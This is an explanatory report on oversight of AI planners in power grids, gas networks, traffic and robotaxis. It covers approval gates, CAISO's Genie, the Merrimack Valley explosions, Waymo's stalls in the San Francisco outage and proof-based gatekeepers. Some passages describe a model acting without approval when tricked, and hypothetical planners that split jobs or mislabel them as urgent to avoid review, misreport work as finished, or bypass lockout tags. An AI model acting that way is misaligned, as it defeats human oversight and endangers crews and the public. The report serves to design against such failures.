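The models were much safer than the script, but they gave up between a quarter and a third of the safe output, mostly by approving only part of a request. Putting the checking procedure in their prompts didn't clearly help. With it there, Haiku broke the limit less often and the other two models more often, but with only 23 requests these differences could be chance. The written procedure was also weaker than the gate's statistical tests, and a script that followed it exactly broke the limit 6 times.

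With Xia's independent gate in place, the trusting script broke the limit only twice in the wrong-phase cases and still released 96% of the safe output. This crude planner with a good gate delivered more power than the careful models and was about as safe. But the 96% comes from only 23 safe requests, and the main experiment suggests that the gate would usually refuse more. When Xia applied the gate to the Claude models' decisions, one of 69 unsafe wrong-phase requests led to a violation, compared with five without it. The gate reduced the safe output they released by at most 4 percentage points.

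In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate's checker themselves. In one version they could act without its approval, and in the other they could not. When approval was optional, Haiku still used the checker in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring approval did not make them safer. Among 50 unsafe requests with a wrong phase label, Haiku broke the limit 9 times when approval was optional and 11 times when it was required, while Sonnet broke it 10 and 13 times. These differences are also small enough to be chance. The requirement reduced the safe output released by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet.

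Making the checker mandatory couldn't prevent these violations because the checker had nearly always approved the decisions that caused them. After a quarter-size trial, 44 of the 135 changes it approved for the models were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial. The requirement did affect a script that never called the checker. With wrong phase labels, the script broke the limit in 18 of 50 unsafe cases when the checker was optional. When the checker was mandatory, the script never broke the limit, but it released no solar power.

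Xia suggests a larger trial where the readings allow it, or a second meter reading to reduce random error. When the gate refuses, an operator should also receive the details of the failed check. If a trial raised the voltage much more than the twin predicted, the operator can send someone to find out which phase the solar system is on, and correct the record before the next request.

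## Repairs that conflict: California's outage requests and the Merrimack Valley gas explosions

An approval gate can pass two conflicting repairs even when its records are perfect. Each planned outage, in which a utility deliberately takes equipment out of service, uses some of the network's spare capacity, and two crews may be relying on the same capacity.

### Four feeders and two crews

Suppose four feeders, each able to carry 50 MW, supply a district that uses 100 MW. A crew asks to take feeder A out of service for a week. The other three can carry 150 MW, and if one of them fails, the remaining two can carry the 100 MW the district needs. The request therefore meets the N-1 rule, which requires the system to keep working after losing any one component.

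Another crew asks to repair feeder B in the same week. With both feeders out, there is 100 MW of capacity for 100 MW of demand, so a check that only compares capacity with demand approves the work. But one fault would then leave a single 50 MW feeder with twice the load it can carry. The operator would have to cut off half the district immediately or risk losing all of it.

Applying the N-1 rule to each request separately doesn't solve this. If the check assumes that everything else is working, the request for B looks the same as the request for A, with 150 MW left after the repair starts and 100 MW after a fault. The check has to include everything that will be out at the same time. If k feeders are out for repair and demand is D, the rule is

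50(4 − k − 1) ≥ D.

When D is 100, only one feeder can be out. At night, when demand might fall to 50 MW, two can be out, so the crews could work on both feeders if one is back in service by morning. On a hot afternoon with demand at 110 MW, even one repair breaks the rule.

In a real network, power doesn't divide so neatly between lines. Software has to put all the planned outages into one model, remove each remaining component in turn and calculate the power flows each time. With 10,000 components and a tenth of a second per calculation, checking one hour of the schedule takes about 17 minutes.

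An AI planner might propose the overlap because repairing both feeders together could save a second road closure. It wouldn't necessarily learn from experience to avoid such overlaps. If each feeder fails about once every two years, the chance that either of the remaining two fails in a given week is about 2%, so about 50 overlaps would go well for every one that ended in a blackout. The N-1 rule should therefore be a fixed limit outside the planner, like the minimum time for a pedestrian crossing.

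The rule also depends on what counts as a single component. If feeders C and D share a trench, a digger can cut both at once. If A were already out for repair, only B would be left, even though only one repair was scheduled.

Street works can conflict in ways that a list of closures doesn't show. Suppose Bridge Street and Mill Road both cross a railway. A water company closes Bridge Street to replace a main and sends traffic over Mill Road. A gas company then asks to dig up Mill Road, where no other work is planned, and the permit office approves. An ambulance now has to use the next bridge. An extra 4 km would add about five minutes at 50 km/h.

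To catch this, the water company's schedule entry has to list the road it relies on as well as the road it closes. Likewise, the entry for feeder A should show that B, C and D must stay in service.

### California's maintenance assistant

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for about 80% of the state and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Over this wider area, it processes more than 500 new outage requests for generation and 200 for transmission a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Khuhro gives these figures in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, in an account of a 2026 talk by CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies CAISO's outage software.

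Three thousand outages make about 4.5 million pairs, far too many for staff to compare by hand. The requests also cluster in spring and autumn, according to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Demand is usually lower in mild weather, so many equipment owners want the same weeks.

In 2025 CAISO began a pilot of OATI's Genie, a language-model assistant for handling outage requests. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work for CAISO, Genie flags anomalies in new requests, extracts details such as the transmission paths affected, and recommends next steps based on operating procedures and similar past events. For example, an operator could ask which requests might limit the next day's use of Path 66, the main link between California and Oregon. The answer would cite the requests and procedures behind it. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan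 state that operators keep the final decision.

The Path 66 question is a useful start toward checking requests jointly because it groups them by the equipment they affect. Genie's "similarity search" could be misleading. Latitude Media reports that it compares each new request with past ones by equipment, location and procedure. In the four-feeder example, the request for B would resemble earlier single-feeder repairs that went well, and the dangerous combination might never have occurred before. CAISO's engineers also run simulations, which are better suited to finding this kind of conflict.

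OATI has made bigger claims for Genie, which it calls the world's first generative and agentic AI platform built for the energy industry, according to the American Public Power Association. An OATI vice president, Abhimanyu Thakur, told Latitude Media that California would become the first state to actively manage power outages with AI. In the same interview, he said that Genie was not really making predictions and described how it could pick out the few relevant documents from hundreds, a useful task but far short of managing outages.

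Genie entered service in 2026, according to OATI. At the end of 2025, CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer, was still calling it a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (2025). In February 2026, the programme for an OATI-sponsored DISTRIBUTECH session, *Here, at last* (2026), described it as "being developed" with CAISO. Later that year, Khuhro wrote that it was "live in a production environment". Each night Genie analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes.

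These results concern speed. Thakur said in July 2025 that the first measure of success would be the total time staff spend reviewing outages. Khuhro puts this at about 40 staff hours for each day of outages, spread across several teams, but doesn't report how much of that time Genie saves or how often it raises false alarms or misses conflicts.

Missed conflicts matter more than speed. Suppose the tool flags 40 of 500 requests, and reviewers study those closely and skim the other 460. A dangerous request among the 460 could get less attention than it would without the tool. Asked about missed events at the talk, the panel recommended comparing AI with classical methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. That defence is weaker if the tool's flags determine where people look, and automation bias may weaken it further. OATI has built synthetic test cases for Genie.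 CAISO could use similar ones to plant known conflicts in a practice schedule and count how many its reviewers catch with and without the tool.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018, a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, disconnected an old gas main that a new one had replaced. Within minutes, fires and explosions broke out across Lawrence and two neighbouring towns. No AI was involved. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts had planned the work, and its plan left out a job the crew needed to do first.

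The local network carried gas at about 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi), low enough for household appliances to use directly. Fourteen regulator stations supplied the network from pipes at about 75 psi. Each station had two regulators in series, one to control the pressure and one as a backup. Each regulator sensed the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line. When that pressure dropped, the regulator opened further.

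At the Winthrop Avenue station, both sensing lines still ran to the old cast-iron main. Shortly before 16:00, the crew, about half a mile away, isolated that main from the new plastic one. As the pressure in the old main fell, both regulators opened fully and released high-pressure gas into the network. At 17:19 a worker measured 2.5 psi at a nearby house, five times the normal pressure.

One house exploded and its chimney fell on a car, killing an 18-year-old man. Twenty-two people went to hospital, including three firefighters, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave the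 area. Columbia Gas shut off gas to 10,894 customers, and it took three months to restore service to most of those affected.

The gas company's monitoring centre, in Ohio, got its first high-pressure alarm at 16:04. Its staff could see the pressure but could not control the network remotely, so they had to telephone a technician. At about 16:30, a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard the rush of gas and shut off the flow.

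Both regulators worked as designed, and the crew followed its instructions. The backup gave no protection because isolating one pipe disabled both regulators. Federal rules already required that no single incident disable both a regulator and its backup, and the station met those rules, but their examples were an explosion in the vault and damage by a vehicle. A nearly identical mistake in El Paso, Texas, in 1977 had sent high-pressure gas into the supply pipes of more than 750 customers.

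Columbia Gas had reviewed the Lawrence project in 2016 and 2017. The department that maintained the regulators and sensing lines signed neither review, because the form made its signature optional. The engineer who wrote the plan relied mostly on a digital map that didn't show sensing lines. The lines were shown in paper files at the company's local centre and in books that technicians carried in their vehicles. The managers who approved the project told investigators that they hadn't checked every step.

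Some staff knew the sensing lines had to move. In October 2016, the construction leader emailed the regulator department about "eventually moving the static lines to the new outlet piping" (static lines are sensing lines). Nobody turned this into a work order. City paving restrictions then delayed the project for more than a year, and almost all the project staff changed. The gas company's parent, NiSource, listed the delay as a contributing factor. The NTSB disagreed, because the same work order would have caused the same accident two years earlier.

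A 2015 company notice warned that isolating a sensing line could be catastrophic, and it required crews to consult the regulator department before digging within 25 feet of a regulator station. But this crew was more than 2,000 feet from the station, so the requirement didn't apply. Software that looks for conflicts between nearby jobs would probably have missed the problem too, because of the distance.

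The day's instructions also followed the same format as those for 12 earlier connections on the project, but this time the crew was abandoning the old main. A search for similar past jobs could have made the plan look routine.

After the accident, the NTSB recommended that 34 states stop exempting gas projects from approval by a licensed professional engineer. Massachusetts had already changed its law in December 2018. A licence requires a degree, two exams and four years of supervised experience. An engineer who stamps a plan must be in charge of the work and is personally accountable for it. The engineer who wrote the Lawrence plan didn't yet have enough experience for the final exam.

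Two licensed engineers had already signed off on the project, so a licence alone would not have prevented the accident. Neither engineer was formally in charge of the project or had to stamp the plans, and the NTSB argues that engineers review plans more thoroughly when they have that responsibility. This is plausible, but the review still depends on the engineer noticing what is missing.

The NTSB also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require pressure protection on these networks that no single operator error or equipment failure can defeat. This recommendation, which is close to an N-1 rule for gas safety, is more robust because the protection works even when every reviewer misses the mistake. Columbia Gas rebuilt the Merrimack Valley network with a pressure regulator at each customer's meter, so a fault in the main is much less likely to reach many homes.

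### From request to work

Several safeguards can stop conflicting repairs. The first is a single schedule shared by everyone who works on the network or digs in the street. In the four-feeder example, the request for B would appear beside the one for A, with the dates and equipment for each. An AI planner weakens this safeguard if it uses its own copy of the schedule, because the copy may lack a job that another company added an hour ago.

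The schedule should also reserve equipment and road segments. Approving the repair of A reserves B, C and D to stay in service, so the request to repair B fails until the dates change. In the street example, the water company's closure reserves Mill Road, which must stay open. The software has to check and record each reservation in one step. Otherwise, two planners could both see an empty schedule and then book the conflicting repairs of A and B.

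A planner can't override a reservation if the schedule enforces it and the planner can't edit other people's entries. It can still leave out something a job relies on, as the engineers did in Lawrence. A language model might help by searching old emails and scanned drawings for equipment missing from the digital map. If it had found the 2016 email, it could have filed a request for a work order to move the sensing lines.

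A permit then authorises one job at one place and time, under stated conditions. Someone other than the planner should issue it, and it should lapse if the plan changes. This matters when an optimiser revises its schedule every night, because work permitted for Tuesday may not be safe on Thursday.

A planner could also avoid scrutiny by changing how it describes the work. After the accident, NiSource began requiring a licensed engineer's seal on complex projects, including new or replacement mains with more than two connections to existing pipes. A planner rewarded for quick approvals might split a job with six connections into three jobs with two each. If the permit office lets crews start emergency repairs and apply afterwards, the planner might also learn to label jobs as urgent. The office can counter this by applying the rules to related jobs as a whole and by checking a sample of the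 emergencies.

Lockout and tagging protect the crew. Before work on feeder A, an operator opens its switches and padlocks them open, with a tag showing who is working and why. The crew tests that the line is dead and connects it to earth. In many systems, each worker adds a personal lock and keeps the key, so nobody can restore the power until the last worker has finished.

An AI planner can't remove a padlock, but control rooms also use electronic tags, which block commands sent to a switch from the operator's screen. If the planner sends its commands by a route that doesn't check the tags, it could try to energise a line that people are touching, so the control system should enforce the tags on every command. Even perfect lockout doesn't protect the district's supply, because a crew can safely lock out B while A is already out.

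The last safeguard is a fresh check just before work starts. Suppose the crews have rearranged their dates so that A is due back on Tuesday evening and B goes out on Wednesday morning. If the work on A overruns, a check on Wednesday at 7.45 am will stop the second crew, provided it uses the actual position of A's switches instead of the planned finish time. The check also needs the latest demand forecast, since a hot day could rule out even one repair. A planner weakens this safeguard if it treats the original approval as final or reports a job as finished because its scheduled end time has passed.

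A check of present conditions isn't always enough. The crew in Lawrence told a manager that they had confirmed normal pressure throughout the network before they removed the last connection between the two mains. That reading couldn't show what the regulators would do once the old main lost pressure. The NTSB urged NiSource to monitor pressure continuously during such work and to have a way to shut down the gas flow immediately at critical points. Pausing before any step that is hard to reverse would also help. The connection was a short bypass pipe with a valve at each end, and the crew closed the valves and then cut the pipe. If they had watched the gauges for several minutes before cutting it, they would probably have seen the pressure rise and could have reopened the valves.

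## People as the last check: control rooms and the San Francisco power cut

Many of the safeguards described so far ultimately rely on a person. TwinGridShield sends blocked commands to an operator, city engineers review Google's signal timings, and California's grid staff make the final decision on outage requests. These people can stop a bad proposal only if they recognise it, and only if there are enough of them when many proposals arrive at once. Researchers have rarely tested how control-room staff respond to bad AI advice. A shortage of people had serious effects in San Francisco in December 2025, when hundreds of driverless taxis asked for human help during a power cut.

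### An assistant for the Greek grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026) describes an assistant for the control room of a high-voltage grid. An operator types a question, such as which lines would be heavily loaded at 6 pm, and a language model picks a tool to answer it. The model can choose from only nine tools, none of which operates a switch. They look up measurements, notifications and network data, run simulations on a digital twin of the Greek grid, or start a forecast.

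Three of the nine tools need the operator's approval. One simulates losing a line, and the other two start forecasts. When the model proposes using one of these, software outside the model pauses the request and shows an approval prompt. The approval works once, for that user, tool and exact set of inputs, and expires after 300 seconds by default. An expiry time matters more for commands that change equipment. Five minutes would be too long in the earlier example of a diversion into a blocked street.

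The model also isn't allowed to write numbers in its answers. It refers to each result by a label, and the software fills in the value. The answer ends with a list that gives each value's unit, time and source. If the model types a number, the software withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead. This happened in 4 of 331 answers.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 test tasks five times each. Some tasks included attempts to trick the model into acting without approval, such as claims of special authority. The model succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs. In every run, the software blocked forbidden tools, enforced the step limit, required approval where it should and supplied all the listed results. These rules also held in 1,416 runs with four different models. When the researchers removed the software layer, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required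 it. This is good evidence for putting the approval step outside the model.

A test script played the operator and approved the proposals, so the study is not evidence about human judgement. In 3 of 60 runs, the task was to simulate the loss of two lines but the model proposed only one, and the study can't show whether a human operator would have noticed.

In 11 of 310 other runs, the model used the wrong data or inputs, such as solar output instead of wind, or the hour next to the one requested. The numbers were accurate but weren't what had been asked for. An operator could catch this by reading the label beside the number, though someone in a hurry might read only the number. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room study of whether operators notice such errors.

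### Operators and AI advice

Some control rooms already have AI tools that advise staff. In Germany, an assistant called ADA-PMB gives train dispatchers real-time recommendations in four regions, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. It shows several options with evidence for and against each, so operators have to compare them instead of simply accepting or rejecting one.

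Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Four completed the 11 steps without help, and the others finished after asking for some. The group scored 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust in AI tools. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated its usability at 92 and their workload at 0, but the researchers had picked two of them for doing well in the first test.

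None of the tasks included poor advice, so the study shows that operators can use the tool but not that they would catch its mistakes. The three operators sometimes skipped the drawing that showed the exact switching actions because they already knew them. That saves time, but it would make an unexpected action easier to miss.

Checking an AI's plan is hardest when an overload is close. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked. As an overload approaches, forecasts become more certain, but operators have less time to decide. Koster and colleagues therefore propose that the AI offer sets of plans a day ahead and a single plan in an emergency. The operator would get the fewest alternatives when there is least time to look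 for a flaw. To compensate, the operator would set limits before the AI starts its search, such as which region it may change.

Everyday habits may also carry over into emergencies. *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (2025) surveyed experienced subway dispatchers in five Chinese cities and analysed 160 valid responses. Dispatchers who relied more on automation in routine work also reported relying on it more in emergencies. Their level of trust had no significant direct effect on emergency reliance. These findings are self-reported, and dispatchers may behave differently in a real emergency.

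*Between compliance and complexity* found a different pattern among ambulance dispatchers, who used an automatic system for assigning ambulances less when events were more complex. This is reassuring if it means experts take over the hard cases. But manual decisions probably take longer, so a city that plans its staffing around the automatic system could be short of people in a major emergency.

Direct measurements of how experts respond to wrong advice have to come from outside control rooms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced group and from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least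 experienced. Grid operators may do better because they can check advice with a power flow calculation, but only if they have time to run it.

The effort of disagreeing with an AI matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A control room that lets operators approve with one click but makes them write a reason for refusing would create the same problem.

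There is some evidence that professionals doing familiar work are less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. The four studies without it all had experts doing tasks that suited their jobs, while five of the nine with it used online workers with no stake in the result. However, the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and many of them still followed the wrong advice.

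Operators can also judge a recommendation better when they see the information behind it. In a two-phase experiment on high-stakes decisions, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* found that showing people the information the AI used reduced overreliance and helped them recognise the AI's limits. Showing operators this information wouldn't prevent a shared-evidence failure, because they would see the same wrong records as the planner and the gate.

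Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) worked with grid, rail and air traffic organisations and concluded in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that the extent to which human oversight is feasible "remains an open question". They warn that current AI tools often add monotonous monitoring, which makes it harder for people to stay engaged. A utility could measure how often its operators catch bad advice by planting some in practice sessions. If TenneT gave each of its eight operators ten flawed recommendations and they caught 60 of the 80, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The uncertainty would be larger if some operators were much better than others.

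### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the city lost power. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's AI was controlling the cars but had no control over the city's signals.

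Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer. Cars waited in the road for a reply, which added to the congestion.

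Waymo's cars normally request help at different times and for different reasons, but during the power cut hundreds needed it at once for the same reason. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. It is unclear how many were working that evening. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company could add remote help as demand rose, but that night it couldn't do so fast enough.

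Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some accounts describe these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the same car could have stopped more than once. City officials counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car in person, while Waymo counted 62. Firefighters or other emergency staff moved at least two cars.

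The stalled cars delayed emergency vehicles. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the city transportation authority's record of the hearing, states that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered responders. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The record doesn't show whether those cars were waiting for confirmation. Signal preemption couldn't have cleared the way at junctions where the signals had no power.

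Emergency staff then had trouble reaching anyone at Waymo who could move the cars. The city's emergency department made 31 calls to the company's hotline for responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a line that reaches a human operator within 30 seconds.

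Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it updated the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also gave hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no figures. The fire and emergency departments had recommended that Waymo connect its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, but the company didn't commit to doing so.

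After the fleet update, the cars will probably make more crossings without asking for human confirmation. The 7,000 crossings that Waymo says passed without incident give some support for this change. However, if the true rate were one incident in 2,300 crossings, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 7,000. People also confirmed some of the crossings, so those don't show how safely the cars would have managed alone.

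On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. KQED later reported that a San Francisco city supervisor had submitted a letter of inquiry about another traffic breakdown on 4 July. In a letter to the federal road-safety regulator on 31 March, US senator Markey (2026) reported that companies' standards and qualifications for remote operators "vary widely". Even a prompt answer may therefore come from someone with little preparation for the decision.

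On 8 July the regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles. It had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the regulator calling this a "functional insufficiency". NHTSA called for meetings about solutions by the end of the month and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency officials had told the regulator that driverless fleets were "backsliding". More remote staff would solve only part of this, because a car that doesn't recognise an emergency scene may not ask for help.

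### Nine hundred requests and ten reviewers

An AI planner that needs human approval could create a similar queue. Suppose ten reviewers each spend two minutes on a request, and together clear 300 an hour. On a normal day they receive 200 an hour and keep up. Then a storm damages equipment across the city, and 900 requests arrive in one hour. The reviewers clear 300, and 600 are left waiting.

If the requests arrive evenly, the queue grows by ten a minute. A request that arrives half an hour into the surge waits an hour, and the last one waits two hours. With the Greek system's 300-second expiry time, nearly two-thirds of the requests would lapse before anyone looked at them. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend 40 seconds on each request instead of two minutes, which would make them more likely to approve whatever the planner recommended.

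A safe default reduces the harm from waiting for a human response. If a planner needs approval to change a signal's timing, the junction can keep its present timing until someone responds, so a long queue of requests mostly means missed improvements. A car that stops in the road while it waits blocks traffic. It could pull over instead, as Waymo's cars eventually did, but it has to do so before the traffic around it comes to a standstill.

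Doing nothing can also be dangerous on a power grid. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes. If a line will overheat in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 8, the operator has 12 minutes to approve it. Reviewers should therefore handle requests in order of this time rather than order of arrival. If the time passes without an answer, a separate protective system has to act, even if that means cutting off some customers.

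Grouping works well when many requests have the same cause. Suppose 800 of the 900 requests come from cars at dark signals in 20 neighbourhoods. A reviewer could spend ten minutes checking each neighbourhood and then answer all the requests from there together. That would take 200 minutes of staff time, and the other 100 requests would take another 200. Ten reviewers could finish everything in about 40 minutes after all the requests had arrived.

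The risk of grouping is that one wrong answer affects about 40 cars. In San Francisco, police officers directed traffic at some dark junctions, where telling cars to treat the signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. Cars need a way to report such exceptions. Grouping could also help staff move cars in the right order. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote staff may struggle to free them if they handle each car separately.

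A city can also limit how many changes a planner may have waiting for review or in progress at once. With a limit of 25 waiting requests, ten reviewers could answer each one within about five minutes. The planner would have to choose which proposals to send first, and equipment not covered by those proposals would keep its present settings. Limiting the changes in progress also restricts the damage if reviewers approve a series of bad ones. Similarly, a robotaxi operator can stop accepting new passengers when the queue reaches a set length, but it has to do so early because this doesn't help cars already stuck at a junction.

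Hiring more people is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive. Matching 900 requests an hour would take 30 reviewers, who would be busy only 22% of the time on a normal day and may lose concentration when idle. On-call staff are cheaper but arrive late. If 20 extra reviewers started half an hour into the surge, 300 requests would already be waiting, and the queue would stay at that length until the surge ended.

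Some of the existing staff should handle only urgent requests. Suppose 20 of the 900 involve a blocked ambulance or a similar danger. One reserved reviewer could deal with all 20, and if they arrived at random, the average wait would be about two minutes. The other nine reviewers would clear 270 of the remaining 880 requests, leaving 610 waiting instead of 600. Emergency dispatchers need a direct line to the reserved reviewer, because a stalled car may not detect an ambulance behind it.

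## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme: mathematical proof as the check

Human reviewers fall behind because they judge one request at a time. A mathematical proof could show in advance that everything a controller might do is safe enough, so nobody would need to approve each command. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme funded by the public Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to produce such proofs for power grids and other critical systems. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) compares the goal with the safety assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

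### The 2024 proposal

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system run equipment only after the system is proved safe enough. Experts and AI assistants first write a mathematical model of the physical system and a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable outcomes and how likely they are allowed to be. An AI system then trains a controller and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. It writes the proof as a certificate, and a small, separately verified program called a proof checker confirms that it is valid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a wider family of methods that use the same components.

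The certificate has to establish a statement of this form:

for every starting condition C in the set I, P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p.

For a grid, the set I might include every pattern of demand and sunshine that the model allows, and p might be one in a million. Testing can't establish this, because testers can only try a limited number of cases. Dalrymple argues that although finding a fault proves there is a problem, passing a test gives little confidence about untried cases.

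The proof could replace step-by-step approval because it covers all the controller's commands at once. People would study the model and the specification before deployment and again whenever either changed. They wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the controller or the proof, since the checker would reject a faulty proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann hopes this will let AI work in fields that now need human oversight "at every step". People would still decide whether to deploy a system and would watch it for anomalies.

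### A tank that stays below its limit

Suppose a storm-water tank is 5 metres deep and an AI planner controls its inlet. The level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute while the inlet is open and can't rise while it is shut. A controller reads the level once a minute and orders the inlet shut if the level is 4.5 metres or more, even if the planner has ordered it open. The valve takes a minute to respond, and water may flow in at the full rate until then.

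If one reading is 4.49 metres, the next could be 4.69. The controller then orders the inlet shut, but water flows for another minute and the level reaches 4.89. That is only one possible sequence of events. The certificate covers all of them with two statements about the moment of each reading:

- If the inlet will be open for the next minute, the level is below 4.7 metres.
- If the inlet will be shut for the next minute, the level is below 4.9 metres.

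The checker confirms that the statements are true when the tank starts, say when it is empty. It then has to show that they remain true after every possible minute:

- If the inlet is open and the level is below 4.5, the level will be below 4.7 a minute later, which satisfies both statements.
- If the inlet is open and the level is between 4.5 and 4.7, the level will be below 4.9 a minute later, and the inlet will then be shut.
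- If the inlet is shut, the level can't rise, so it stays below 4.9. The inlet can reopen only after a reading below 4.5, so the level is still below 4.7 when it does.

These cases cover everything that can happen in the tank. The statements are true at the start and stay true after every minute, so the level never reaches 5 metres. This holds even if the planner chooses its commands at random, so nobody needs to approve them.

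### Hard to find, easy to check

The checker would reject a certificate stating only that the level is always below 5 metres. The statement is true, but it allows a level of 4.95 metres with the inlet open, which would lead to 5.15 metres a minute later. The tank never reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out. The successful certificate does so by taking the valve's position into account.

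Finding the right statements takes a few minutes for one tank, but in a drainage network with 100 connected tanks, the inlets alone have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of positions. An AI system might try thousands of certificates before finding one that works, but the checker only has to confirm the one that works. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes much longer than confirming that 83 × 97 does.

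For larger systems, Ammann suggests training a neural network to serve as the certificate. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number, like its energy. If the number always falls until the system settles, the system must be stable. A neural network can learn such a function when nobody can write one by hand.

Checking a certificate takes less computation than finding one, but it can still take a lot. Dividing the voltage at each of 100 points on a grid into ten bands gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. No checker could go through them individually, so it has to use calculations that cover many at once. These may overestimate how far the voltage could move, so the checker may reject a safe controller. In a later revision of the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple also allowed risk estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit. Such an estimate may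 be useful, but a city couldn't treat it as a firm bound.

The best precedents are in software. Researchers first verified the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, in 2009, when it had under 10,000 lines of code. HACMS, a US defence research programme, used verified components such as seL4 in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by test teams. Ammann acknowledges that larger programs have taken steeply more effort to prove correct, and is betting that AI will change this.

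### The infrastructure projects

The programme funded nine British teams to explore applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One of them, Oxford's SAGEflex, deals with batteries, heat pumps and electric cars, which could help balance the grid by shifting when they use power. One control centre couldn't direct the millions of these devices that will exist. Multi-agent reinforcement learning could let each device control its own power use, but the Oxford team says that grid operators haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists the project's aims as a graded set of test problems, a platform for training and testing controllers, and an extension to support ARIA's gatekeeper.

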